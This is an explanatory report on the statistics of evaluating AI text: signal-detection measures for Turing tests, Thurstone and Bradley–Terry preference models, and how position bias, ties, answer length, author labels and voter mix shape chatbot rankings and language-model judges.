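| 200 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 89% |

Picking out good judges therefore takes about 100 verdicts from each judge, unless they are as good as Russell and colleagues' frequent users. Estimating the average and spread across judges takes far fewer verdicts per judge. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease*, which reports an online test of perception, used a hierarchical model because such models can recover group values from a large sample with few trials per person. Twenty verdicts from each of several hundred judges would be a reasonable plan.

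One verdict per judge is not enough even with a million judges. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment played one game each and called 67% of the humans and 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses human. At least three very different crowds would produce these rates:

- Every interrogator has a d′ of 0.34 and the same cut-off.
- Every interrogator has a d′ of 0.48, but their cut-offs have a spread of 1.
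- Thirteen interrogators in 100 never make a mistake, and the other 87 have no sensitivity and call everyone human 62% of the time.

No statistical method can distinguish these three crowds from the two percentages alone, because all three would produce the same percentages. Having each interrogator play repeated games would distinguish them. In the first crowd, an interrogator's verdict on one human would not help predict their verdict on the next. In the second, interrogators who accepted one witness would be more likely to accept another, whether human or machine. In the third, the same 13% of interrogators would keep judging every witness correctly.

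## Can a preference vote be analysed in the same way?

A preference vote is a forced choice, like the three-party Turing test, but it has no known correct answer. The same model still applies, because each of the two responses makes an impression on the voter, who picks the one that seems better. With enough votes, researchers can estimate how much better one response seems and how strongly the voter favours the first position, but they can't tell from the votes alone how well the voter judges quality.

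### Two models from one picture

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* explained how to place handwriting samples or children's drawings on a scale by having people compare them in pairs. Because the same person may prefer one sample on one occasion and the other on the next, Thurstone treated a sample's apparent excellence as a number that varies around an average, following a bell curve.

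Suppose that the answers of two chatbots have bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two impressions vary independently. The gap between the averages is then:

**gap = √2 · z(win rate)**

This is the forced-choice formula for d′, with a gap in quality in place of the distance between humans and machines.

Thurstone also considered impressions that are correlated. A voter in a generous mood may think better of both answers, which makes the correlation positive, and this shared part cancels out in the comparison. A brilliant answer can also make the one beside it look worse, which makes the correlation negative. A win rate of 69% implies a gap of 0.70 if the impressions are independent, 0.50 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.86 if it is −0.5. One pair isn't enough to estimate the correlation. Thurstone calculated that estimating a common correlation, along with a separate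 spread for every sample, takes at least five samples.

The Bradley–Terry model starts from the same picture but gives the difference between impressions a logistic curve, a bell shape with heavier tails. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write that researchers usually prefer it to the normal curve because it fits real data better and is easier to compute. The gap is then the log-odds of winning:

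**gap = ln[win rate / (1 − win rate)]**

Multiplying this gap by about 174 converts it to Elo points, the scale used in chess.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap (log-odds) | Thurstone gap (comparable to d′) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 | 382 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 798 |

For win rates near 50%, multiplying the log-odds gap by 0.89 gives the equivalent d′. The two models differ noticeably only when one side nearly always wins.

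With three or more candidates, the models also make testable predictions. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, both models predict that A will beat C about 69% of the time. A very different result would mean that one score per candidate isn't enough to explain the votes.

The lack of an answer key matters most for the sign of the gap. When interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, d′ was −0.87 because the researchers knew who the human was. In a preference vote, a candidate that wins 73% of the time gets the higher score. Voters who consistently preferred worse answers would produce the same data as voters who preferred better ones, so researchers cannot detect reversed sensitivity from the votes. The law originally concerned tasks with a correct answer, such as comparing weights. Thurstone called its extension to preferences "a rather severe test"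 in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

### Position bias as the criterion

A voter who favours whichever answer appears first needs less evidence to choose it. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds a constant to the log-odds:

**log-odds of winning when first = gap + position bias**

**log-odds of winning when second = gap − position bias**

These equations have the same form as the two used to derive d′ and c. Half the sum of the log-odds gives the gap, and half the difference gives the position bias, which acts as a criterion with its sign reversed.

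Suppose that a candidate is truly better than its opponent by a log-odds gap of 1, and that the voter has a position bias of 2:

| | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate appears first | 95% | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Candidate appears second | 27% | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Average of the two win rates | 61% | 0.45 |

The average of 3 and −1 is 1, the true gap. But if a researcher averages the win rates first and then converts the result, the gap comes out as only 0.45, even though the candidate appeared equally often in each position.

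The gap shrinks because position determines most of the votes. With two equally good answers, this voter would choose the first 88% of the time. The candidate's higher quality raises its win rate from 88% to 95% when it appears first and from 12% to 27% when it appears second, an average gain of 11 points. Without position bias, the same difference in quality would have raised the win rate from 50% to 73%.

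The effect is small for mild biases and grows quickly. For a true gap of 1 and balanced orders:

| Position bias | First answer chosen when both are equally good | Candidate's average win rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 88% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 95% | 55% | 0.20 |

The 61% accurately describes what happened, and it is the right number for estimating how often these voters will choose the candidate on this website. Balancing the orders has kept position from favouring either candidate. The error is to treat the 61% as a measure of how much better the candidate's answers seemed.

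Averaging also distorts the scale. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, with a position bias of 2. After averaging over the two orders, each neighbouring pair has an apparent gap of 0.45, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a gap of 0.90 between A and C, or a win rate of 71%. The actual average would be 74%, because averaging shrinks larger gaps proportionally less. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that when judges have a position bias, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores usually cannot fit the averaged votes. It recommends keeping the order in the data and estimating the bias from it.

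Position bias can be separated from ability only if the order varies suitably. If a new chatbot always appears first against a set of older ones, and the older ones never face each other, its win rates give only the sum of its lead and the position bias. A lead of 1 with no bias would produce the same 73% win rate as no lead with a bias of 1. Showing even one of the pairs in both orders would solve the problem in principle, provided the bias is the same for every pair.

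### Ties and the cut-offs behind them

Thurstone's law allows no "equal" verdicts, but many preference votes do. Rao and Kupper proposed a model for ties in 1967, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains its reasoning. A judge may not perceive small differences sharply enough to have a preference, so the judge declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. This puts two cut-offs on the scale, one on each side of zero. Position bias moves both in the same direction, while a stronger reluctance to name a winner moves them apart.

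Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This is equivalent to a voter first deciding whether there is a winner, then picking one according to the Bradley–Terry model. The voter is more likely to decide there is a winner when the gap between the two options is large. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a similar two-step model for a different task, in which a language model compares texts and names the features on which they differ. A feature the language model doesn't mention counts as evidence that the texts are similar in that respect, much as a tie would.

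The choice of model affects what a researcher should do with the ties. The table assumes a true gap of 1 and voters who call equally good answers a tie half the time:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if a tie counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping the ties gives the right gap if Davidson's model is true and exaggerates it if Rao and Kupper's is true. Counting each tie as half a win makes the gap too small in both cases. Ameli and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of Chatbot Arena counted ties this way. This method may still produce the right ranking. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every pair has the same number of comparisons, Davidson's model ranks candidates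 in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

Neither model fits Chatbot Arena data well with a single tie setting for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. When they let each chatbot contribute its own amount to the threshold, the error fell by a factor of about 100. The tendency to declare a tie therefore depends on the voters, the gap and which chatbots are competing, so an estimated tie threshold should not be interpreted purely as a trait of the voters. One plausible reason is that two chatbots with nearly identical answers will tie more often than two that are equally good in different ways.

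A tie threshold also differs from the standard behind Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes, which depends on how good the answers are, not how far apart they are. Choices between answers can't be used to measure that overall level, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the gaps, and so the predicted win rates, unchanged. A candidate can therefore top a preference ranking even when all the candidates are poor.

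### A slope for each judge

Some judges respond to small differences in quality and others hardly notice large ones. To represent this, researchers multiply the gap by a slope for each judge:

**log-odds of choosing the first answer = slope × gap + position bias**

In a preference vote, the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's, and the slope is the judge's sensitivity to that gap. The slope can't be estimated from one judge's ordinary votes, because only the product of slope and gap affects them. A 55% win rate requires a product of 0.2, which could come from a sharp judge with a slope of 2 and two answers only 0.1 apart, or from a careless judge with a slope of 0.1 and answers 2 apart. Doubling every score and halving every slope would leave all the predictions the same.

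Researchers can compare the sensitivity of judges who see the same pairs. If one judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, and neither has a position bias, their log-odds are 1.0 and 0.41, so the first is about 2.5 times as sensitive. To measure sensitivity in absolute terms, researchers need pairs in which one response is known to be better, such as a good answer and a copy with a planted error.

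A low slope also describes only one kind of carelessness. A judge who reads everything imprecisely will still choose correctly if the gap between the answers is large enough, but one who clicks at random on half the votes will never choose the better answer more than 75% of the time, however large the gap. These judges are hard to tell apart on close pairs, where random clicking on half the votes has the same effect as halving the slope.

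*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges, shows that position bias can make a judge look less sensitive than it is. The OSCAR model is a Bradley–Terry model with a separate slope and position bias for each judge, and further terms for answer length and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own family of models. In one calculation, the judge has a slope of 1 and a position bias of 1, and the better answer appears first in only 40% of comparisons. Leaving position out of the model lowers the estimated slope to 0.53. With balanced orders, the estimate would still be only about 0.8, so part of the drop comes from the imbalance and part from the bias itself.

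Liu and colleagues derive a simple rule for balanced orders and nearly equal answers. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which the judge picks the second. Leaving position out of the analysis multiplies the slope by about 1 − D². If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimated slope is about 36% of the true slope. In the worked example with a position bias of 2, D is 0.76 and the rule gives 0.42, close to the apparent gap of 0.45.

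Liu and colleagues tested this on votes by 18 language models. For Llama-4-Scout, a model from Meta, the estimated slope rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once they included position. Slopes rose for 14 of the 15 judges for which they could calculate a ratio, though the rise was statistically clear for only six. The ratios closely followed the 1 − D² rule, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the gaps are small and the orders balanced, fitting the two models to the same votes almost forces that ratio, whether or not the judge behaves as the model assumes.

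Prediction is a better test. Including position reduced the error in predicting votes on unseen questions by 14% to 23% across four datasets, so position clearly influenced which answer the judges chose. The scores themselves improved less, with the error falling by only about 1.5% when Liu and colleagues used them to predict human votes on the same chatbots' answers. But the adjustment moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, to the top of a ranking of six chatbots, which matched the ranking from human votes.

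Adjusting for position doesn't make every judge's votes useful. One judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Its estimated slope was zero even after the adjustment. Such a judge might have some ability to recognise quality, but its votes contain almost no information about that ability.

Collecting more votes doesn't fix a model that omits the judges' biases. Liu and colleagues simulated votes by five biased judges on eight candidates and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the win rates between candidates. With 1,000 votes, the intervals from a model without bias terms contained the true win rate 55% of the time. With 10,000 votes, they contained it only 36% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong values.

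Even a model with all the right terms may have no unique solution. Suppose that two developers each supply one candidate and one judge, and both judges choose each candidate half the time. The candidates may be equally good and the judges fair. Or candidate A may be better by 1, while A's judge marks down its own developer's candidate by 1 and B's judge favours its own by 1. Both explanations fit the votes. Adding a judge from a third developer could show which is right. If that judge were unbiased and had a slope of 1, it would choose A 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

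### Different tastes and circular preferences

A judge who calls a machine human has made a mistake, but a voter who prefers the less popular of two answers may just have different taste. The slope model can't represent differences in taste, because it assumes that all judges share one ranking and differ only in how closely they follow it. Liu and colleagues allow only positive slopes, so a judge with taste exactly opposite to everyone else's would get a slope near zero, like someone who votes at random.

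Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, faced this problem with human experts. They asked eight clinicians to rate answers to questions about psychiatric triage and record-keeping, written to have several defensible answers. They turned 657 sets of ratings into pairwise preferences and gave each expert a slope and a constant, while treating most of the disagreement as legitimate. The answer preferred by the question's author always ranked in the top three of five with these terms, but sometimes came last without them. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this isn't an ideal measure of success, since it rewards agreement with one expert on questions chosen for their ambiguity.

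The researchers wanted the extra terms to reflect, among other things, that some experts are stricter than others. But lowering all of an expert's ratings by 20 points doesn't change their pairwise preferences, just as a general leaning towards "human" cancels out in a forced choice. The slopes also depend partly on the researchers' choices, because the analysis pulled them towards 1 and kept them between 0.5 and 2. An expert who truly disagreed with the others therefore couldn't get a negative slope.

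Differences in taste also change the meaning of a win rate. A chatbot may win 55% of votes because every voter finds the two answers almost equally good, or because 55% of voters strongly prefer its style and the other 45% strongly prefer its rival's. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.2 in both cases, but in the second it doesn't match any voter's preference. Thurstone saw this risk in 1927 when he extended his law from one observer to a group, which he thought was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

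Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. If everyone is nearly indifferent and votes independently each time, a voter's second vote will match the first 50.5% of the time. If the voters have firm and opposite tastes, it will match nearly every time. Most published votes can't be used for this check because each person sees a given pair only once.

Even a single voter may also not judge quality on a single scale. A chatbot that wins 70% of votes on programming questions and 40% on poems wins 55% overall if the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and 64% if four-fifths of the prompts are about programming. Its overall score therefore depends on what people asked. The measured effects of answer length and presentation raise a similar problem, because voters may sincerely value things a researcher regards as bias.

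When voters judge chatbots on several qualities, their combined preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three chatbots A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every voter is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so it wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would reduce the uncertainty around this prediction without correcting it.

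The models assume that such circles don't occur. Ameli and colleagues state the condition that if A wins at least half its votes against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A must do at least as well against C as in the better of those two results. Researchers can check this condition by estimating each pair's win rate separately. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) include this approach in a statistical framework for automated graders. They point out that the usual measures of agreement between graders miss circular preferences, because two judges with the same circular preferences would agree perfectly.

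The check works properly only if each pair appears in both orders. Suppose A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A, and the first answer wins 60% of the time in every pair. This could happen because the three chatbots are equally good and voters have a position bias of 0.41, or because voters have circular preferences and no position bias. Cai and colleagues show that a loop like this is enough to estimate position bias even if no pair appears in both orders, but their proof assumes that each chatbot has a single score. Swapping the order would show which explanation is right. A's win rate against B would fall to 40% if the cause was position bias and stay at 60% if voters really preferred A.

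## How much of a preference result comes from length, labels and the choice of voters?

A preference score reflects everything that influenced the voters, not only quality. A longer answer may win because it says more or because it looks thorough. Readers may favour a text because of who they think wrote it, and a different group of voters might have chosen differently.

### Longer answers or better ones?

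Preference votes have no correct answer, so in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created answers of deliberately different quality. They took 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each at three levels, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. Then 51 practising US lawyers compared pairs of answers to the same task and chose the one intended to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

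In 99.3% of the comparisons, that answer was also the longer one. A typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate answer to the same task. The 66.9% could therefore come from lawyers who recognise good work fairly well, or from lawyers who mildly prefer long documents. With so few exceptions, the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

How much the two answers differed in length seemed to matter little. Lawyers chose the better-built answer in 64% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest length differences and 66% in the quarter with the largest. If length influenced them, they must have responded mainly to which answer was longer, not to how much longer.

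To test this, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one under the same quality instructions. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. When twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again with these new versions, the excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

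Suppose that the reversal changed only the direction in which length pulled the lawyers:

**win rate before = 50% + other differences + length**

**win rate after = 50% + other differences − length**

Half the drop, 13.3 points, is associated with length. This is about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original lead of 20.3 points over chance. The remaining 7 points correspond to an estimated win rate of about 57% for excellent answers against weaker answers of equal length. Calculating in log-odds hardly changes the split.

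With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for length's share of the lead runs from about 43% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues also warn that this share isn't necessarily a bias. Good legal work often requires attention to unusual cases and competing interpretations, which takes space. Some of the lengthened answers may have contained useful analysis that the shorter versions lacked, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. Or the extra words may have been padding that made the answers worse, in which case the calculation understates the effect of length. A cleaner test would shorten the excellent answers without removing any of their points, though someone would have to check that nothing useful was lost.

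The study's main conclusion is that comparing answers in pairs works better than scoring them against a checklist, but part of that advantage may come from length having more influence on paired comparisons. When lawyers used checklists written by legal experts, the better-built answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time. That is 13 points below the result for paired comparisons, but only about 3 points below the 57% estimated for pairs of equal length. The second gap is rough, because the 57% comes from a subset of the pairs and nobody repeated the checklist scoring with the lengths reversed.

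### Adjusting a ranking for length

A public leaderboard can't rewrite its chatbots' answers, but it can estimate the effect of length from the votes. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, much like the term for position bias:

**log-odds of winning = gap + weight × difference in length**

Chatbot Arena's version, called "style control", adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The regression estimates the weights of these features and the chatbots' scores together. In an invented example, one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a log-odds lead of 0.41. If its answers are usually longer, and the regression estimates from all the votes that the extra length adds 0.25, its adjusted lead is 0.16, equivalent to a 54% win rate.

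As with position, this works only if length varies separately from the chatbot's identity, so the chatbot that usually writes more must sometimes give the shorter answer. In the original *JUDGMENTBENCH* votes, the better-built answer was almost never the shorter one, so the researchers needed new answers.

The adjusted score estimates how often a chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This makes it harder for a developer to climb the ranking by adding headings and extra paragraphs. But users may want a full explanation, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. If a chatbot's answers are short because it leaves out half the steps of a recipe, the adjustment would raise its score even though it deserved to lose those votes. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it includes only the length and formatting of the answers, not the reasons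 for them.

Measuring content as well as length helps separate their effects. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection of votes by 102 researchers on AI answers to scientific questions. Their regression included the length of each answer, its citations and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. The same increase in the length difference lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

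So these voters preferred answers that contained more information, but apparently not answers that used more words to give the same information. They also preferred answers with fewer citations, so they weren't simply impressed by signs of thoroughness. They were researchers judging scientific answers with access to the cited sources, and casual website visitors may behave differently.

Hou and colleagues' adjusted ranking of the 23 models differs only moderately from SciArena's own. They report a correlation of 0.92 between the two, which corresponds to a typical move of two or three places. Part of that movement may come from differences between the two calculations other than the adjustment. A move of that size could still change which of two neighbouring models a buyer chooses.

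### The same text under a different label

The effect of labels is easier to isolate than the effect of length, because researchers can change the stated author without changing the text. Any difference in the votes must then come from the judges.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from online workers who compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. These models are long obsolete, but the design is still useful. Some participants saw no labels, some saw the correct labels and others saw the labels swapped. The percentages show how often they chose the text that a human had written:

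| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the "human" label (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

The last column treats the label like a position on the screen, so the label's effect is half the difference in log-odds between correct and swapped labels. An effect of 0.7 means people would choose the text labelled "human" 67% of the time if the texts were equally good.

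Half the sum of the log-odds gives the difference between the texts themselves. This difference slightly favours the AI texts and predicts that people without labels would choose the human text 48%, 41% and 47% of the time. The actual figures are close to these predictions for rephrasing and persuasion, and four points higher for summaries. The label affected people's choices more than the text did on all three tasks.

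The "over 30%" preference for human labels reported in the study's abstract is a relative increase. For rephrasing, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points. Some of that rise may come from the experiment's design. Two contrasting labels side by side make its purpose fairly obvious, so participants may have chosen the human text because they felt they ought to.

An experiment on short stories avoided this contrast. Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, gave each reader one story and told half the readers that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. The final version had 1,682 readers. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, a Russian news report, adds that the researchers used three human stories from literary magazines and collections and three corresponding ones by ChatGPT.

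Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). Believing that a human had written an AI story raised its rating by a further 3%. If a human label adds the same 3% to both kinds of story, and a human story labelled as AI scores 100 for quality, the same story would score 103 with its correct label. An AI story would score 106 if labelled correctly and 109 if labelled as human.

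With correct labels, then, the AI stories would still lead in this experiment, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' experiment correct labels put the human texts ahead. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger than the evidence that the AI stories are better. Readers saw both kinds of story under both labels, so the quality of particular stories can't explain the label's effect. The AI stories' lead depends on only three stories of each kind, however many people read them.

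Other experiments on creative writing found a bias towards human labels. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants judged writing more harshly when they believed AI had written it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants compared literary exercises by Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, under correct, swapped or no labels. The same text did better when it was labelled as human-written. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that there were 556 participants and that a panel of language models had a bias 2.5 times as strong as the human participants'.

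*Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect of labels on ratings of short stories, but with roughly 250 readers in three groups, it was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size that Sears and Weisberg found in their much larger experiment. Readers gave stories labelled as human an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.52 for those labelled as AI. That is a 4% difference, about the same as in Sears and Weisberg's experiment.

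Stories without a label got the lowest average, 4.37, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If readers normally assumed a human author, these stories should have scored like those labelled as human, but the result is only weak evidence about what readers assume.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that labels sometimes don't matter. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they intended to share it, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Feelings about the author may have less influence on whether an argument changes a reader's mind than on how good a reader thinks a story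 is.

### Human writing, or writing believed to be human?

Even without labels, readers can guess who wrote each text. If they prefer the texts they think are human, their belief may have influenced their preference, or they may have assumed that the text they liked better was the human one. Researchers can't tell which happened by asking for both judgments, but they can test whether belief affects preference by assigning labels at random.

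Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled condition shows that people can recognise human writing without preferring it. Participants identified the human text about 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion, but 56.9% of the time for summaries. The summary result, from about 1,800 guesses, is well above chance and gives a d′ of 0.25, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell the texts apart. Summaries were also the task on which participants preferred the human text least often, 45% of the time.

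Readers had more trouble with short stories. Sears and Weisberg ran two further experiments in which people read a human story and an AI story without labels and guessed who wrote each. Accuracy was 39.9% among 424 people and 52.0% among 481. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that participants were "unable to tell the difference". The 52.0% result fits that conclusion, but 39.9% is clearly below chance. If 39.9% is the share of correct verdicts and readers had no bias towards answering "human" or "AI", their d′ was about −0.5, which means they tended to take the AI story for the human one.

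Such a mistake could make AI stories more popular in an unlabelled vote, because readers would favour stories they thought a human had written. It can't easily explain the AI stories' lead in the main experiment, where everyone received a label. Within each group, readers who believed their labels thought the human and AI stories had the same kind of author, and the AI stories still did better. Those readers seem to have preferred ChatGPT's stories and, separately, stories they believed to be human.

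For expert judges too, recognizing human text is different from preferring it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language-technology researchers and students judged texts in nine languages, each working only in languages they spoke natively. They identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time on average, mostly by choosing between a human and a machine text. Accuracy ranged from about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on several sets of news stories.

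The annotators' preferences were evenly split, but they strongly tended to favour the machine's text when they couldn't clearly identify the source. Perhaps they gave human texts extra credit only when they recognised them as human. But the machine texts that are hardest to recognise may also be the best written, in which case the annotators would prefer them whatever they believed about the source. Wang and colleagues could separate these explanations by swapping labels on the same pairs.

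### Who votes?

A preference result can reverse depending on whether the voters are experts. University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which writing experts and ordinary readers compared human and AI stories. When the AI had only simple instructions, the experts favoured the human stories, but many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on particular authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing.

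When experts and ordinary readers have different preferences, the mix of voters can decide the winner. Suppose experts choose the human story 80% of the time and ordinary readers choose it 40% of the time. The human story wins 60% of the votes on a panel with equal numbers of both groups, but only 44% if one voter in ten is an expert.

Even within one group, a 60% win rate may reflect a slight preference that everyone shares or strong preferences that differ between voters, and the level of agreement between voters often can't show which. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time, almost the same as the better-built answer's 66.9% win rate. We would expect about this much agreement if every lawyer had a two-thirds chance of choosing the better-built answer, but also if two-thirds of the lawyers always chose it and the rest never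 did.

Leaving out one lawyer at a time gives a better test. When Yang and colleagues did this, the overall win rate never rose above 67.5%. The lawyers made 30 comparisons each on average, so removing one who had always chosen the weaker answer would have raised the rate to about 68.2%. The panel therefore almost certainly didn't contain a large minority with completely opposite preferences, though the lawyers could still have differed considerably.

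Voters' countries and values could also affect their preferences, but these experiments can't show how much. All the lawyers worked in the US, and Zhu and colleagues recruited from four mainly English-speaking countries. Wang and colleagues covered nine languages, but often had only one annotator for a set of texts. A difference between, say, the Hindi and Italian results could come from the texts, the languages or the two people who judged them.

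### Do clinicians prefer the safer answer?

Even experts may vote on something other than what a researcher wants to measure. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, who compared medical answers by 13 models without knowing which model had written which answer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative ratings for clinically significant problems. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety.

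The most preferred model in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got a negative rating for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. The gap in their Bradley–Terry scores implies that GPT-OSS-120B would have a win rate of only 52% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Across the 12 models in the published table, preference and harmlessness are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06 between a model's place in the ranking and its failure rate. (One of the study's figures gives −0.64, which doesn't match the table.) The near-zero correlation may partly reflect which cases each model received, because the models didn't answer the same questions. Models that can read images more often faced difficult cases such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Harder cases raise a model's failure rate but don't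 necessarily lower its preference score, because its opponent in each vote answers the same question.

Individual votes avoid this problem. For about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician voted and rated both answers:

| Quality | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

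Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was rated no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes. Nearly all of those were ties, so the clinician had to choose on some other basis. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything. Even so, the votes seem to have followed the clinicians' own safety ratings quite closely.

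The study also compares how well different features predict the votes. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588 on a measure of fit where 0 means that the features don't help, slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups largely overlap. The study classes completeness as a surface feature, which is odd because an incomplete medical answer may omit the symptom that should send a patient to hospital. The small difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

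Preference rankings don't measure safety, because a model can rank first even when all the answers are poor. Of 1,226 answers about ECGs, 89.9% had a clinically significant problem with accuracy or harmlessness, and a hospital could not tell this from a preference score.

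## Do language models used as judges have the same biases, and can they be corrected for?

Researchers and companies often use language models in place of human raters, because a model can compare thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. The resulting scores tend to be reported as measures of quality or human preference, but they also include any bias in the judge. Like people, model judges are influenced by the position and length of an answer, and they also tend to favour answers by related models. But they are easier to study than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question repeatedly and change one detail each time.

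### Human or AI? Small models as judges

GPT-5 was good at recognising its own short answers, but smaller models can be poor judges of authorship. Laubrock tested base and post-trained versions of six openly available models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Base models have only learned to predict text, while post-training uses example dialogues and feedback to turn them into assistants. The models classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries as written by a human or an AI. Laubrock used the log-odds that a model gave to the answer "AI" as a graded rating, so the d′ values don't depend on the model's cut-off between the two answers.

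Swapping the order in which the question names "human" and "AI", or changing the stated share of AI-written texts, should move the criterion (c) without changing sensitivity, and the results roughly matched this prediction. Swapping the order moved c by 0.78 on average, and raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved it by 1.19. Sensitivity changed by only about 0.15 in each case, in no consistent direction. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order of the options and none of them with the other, so a pass rate from such a judge depends more on the prompt than on the texts.

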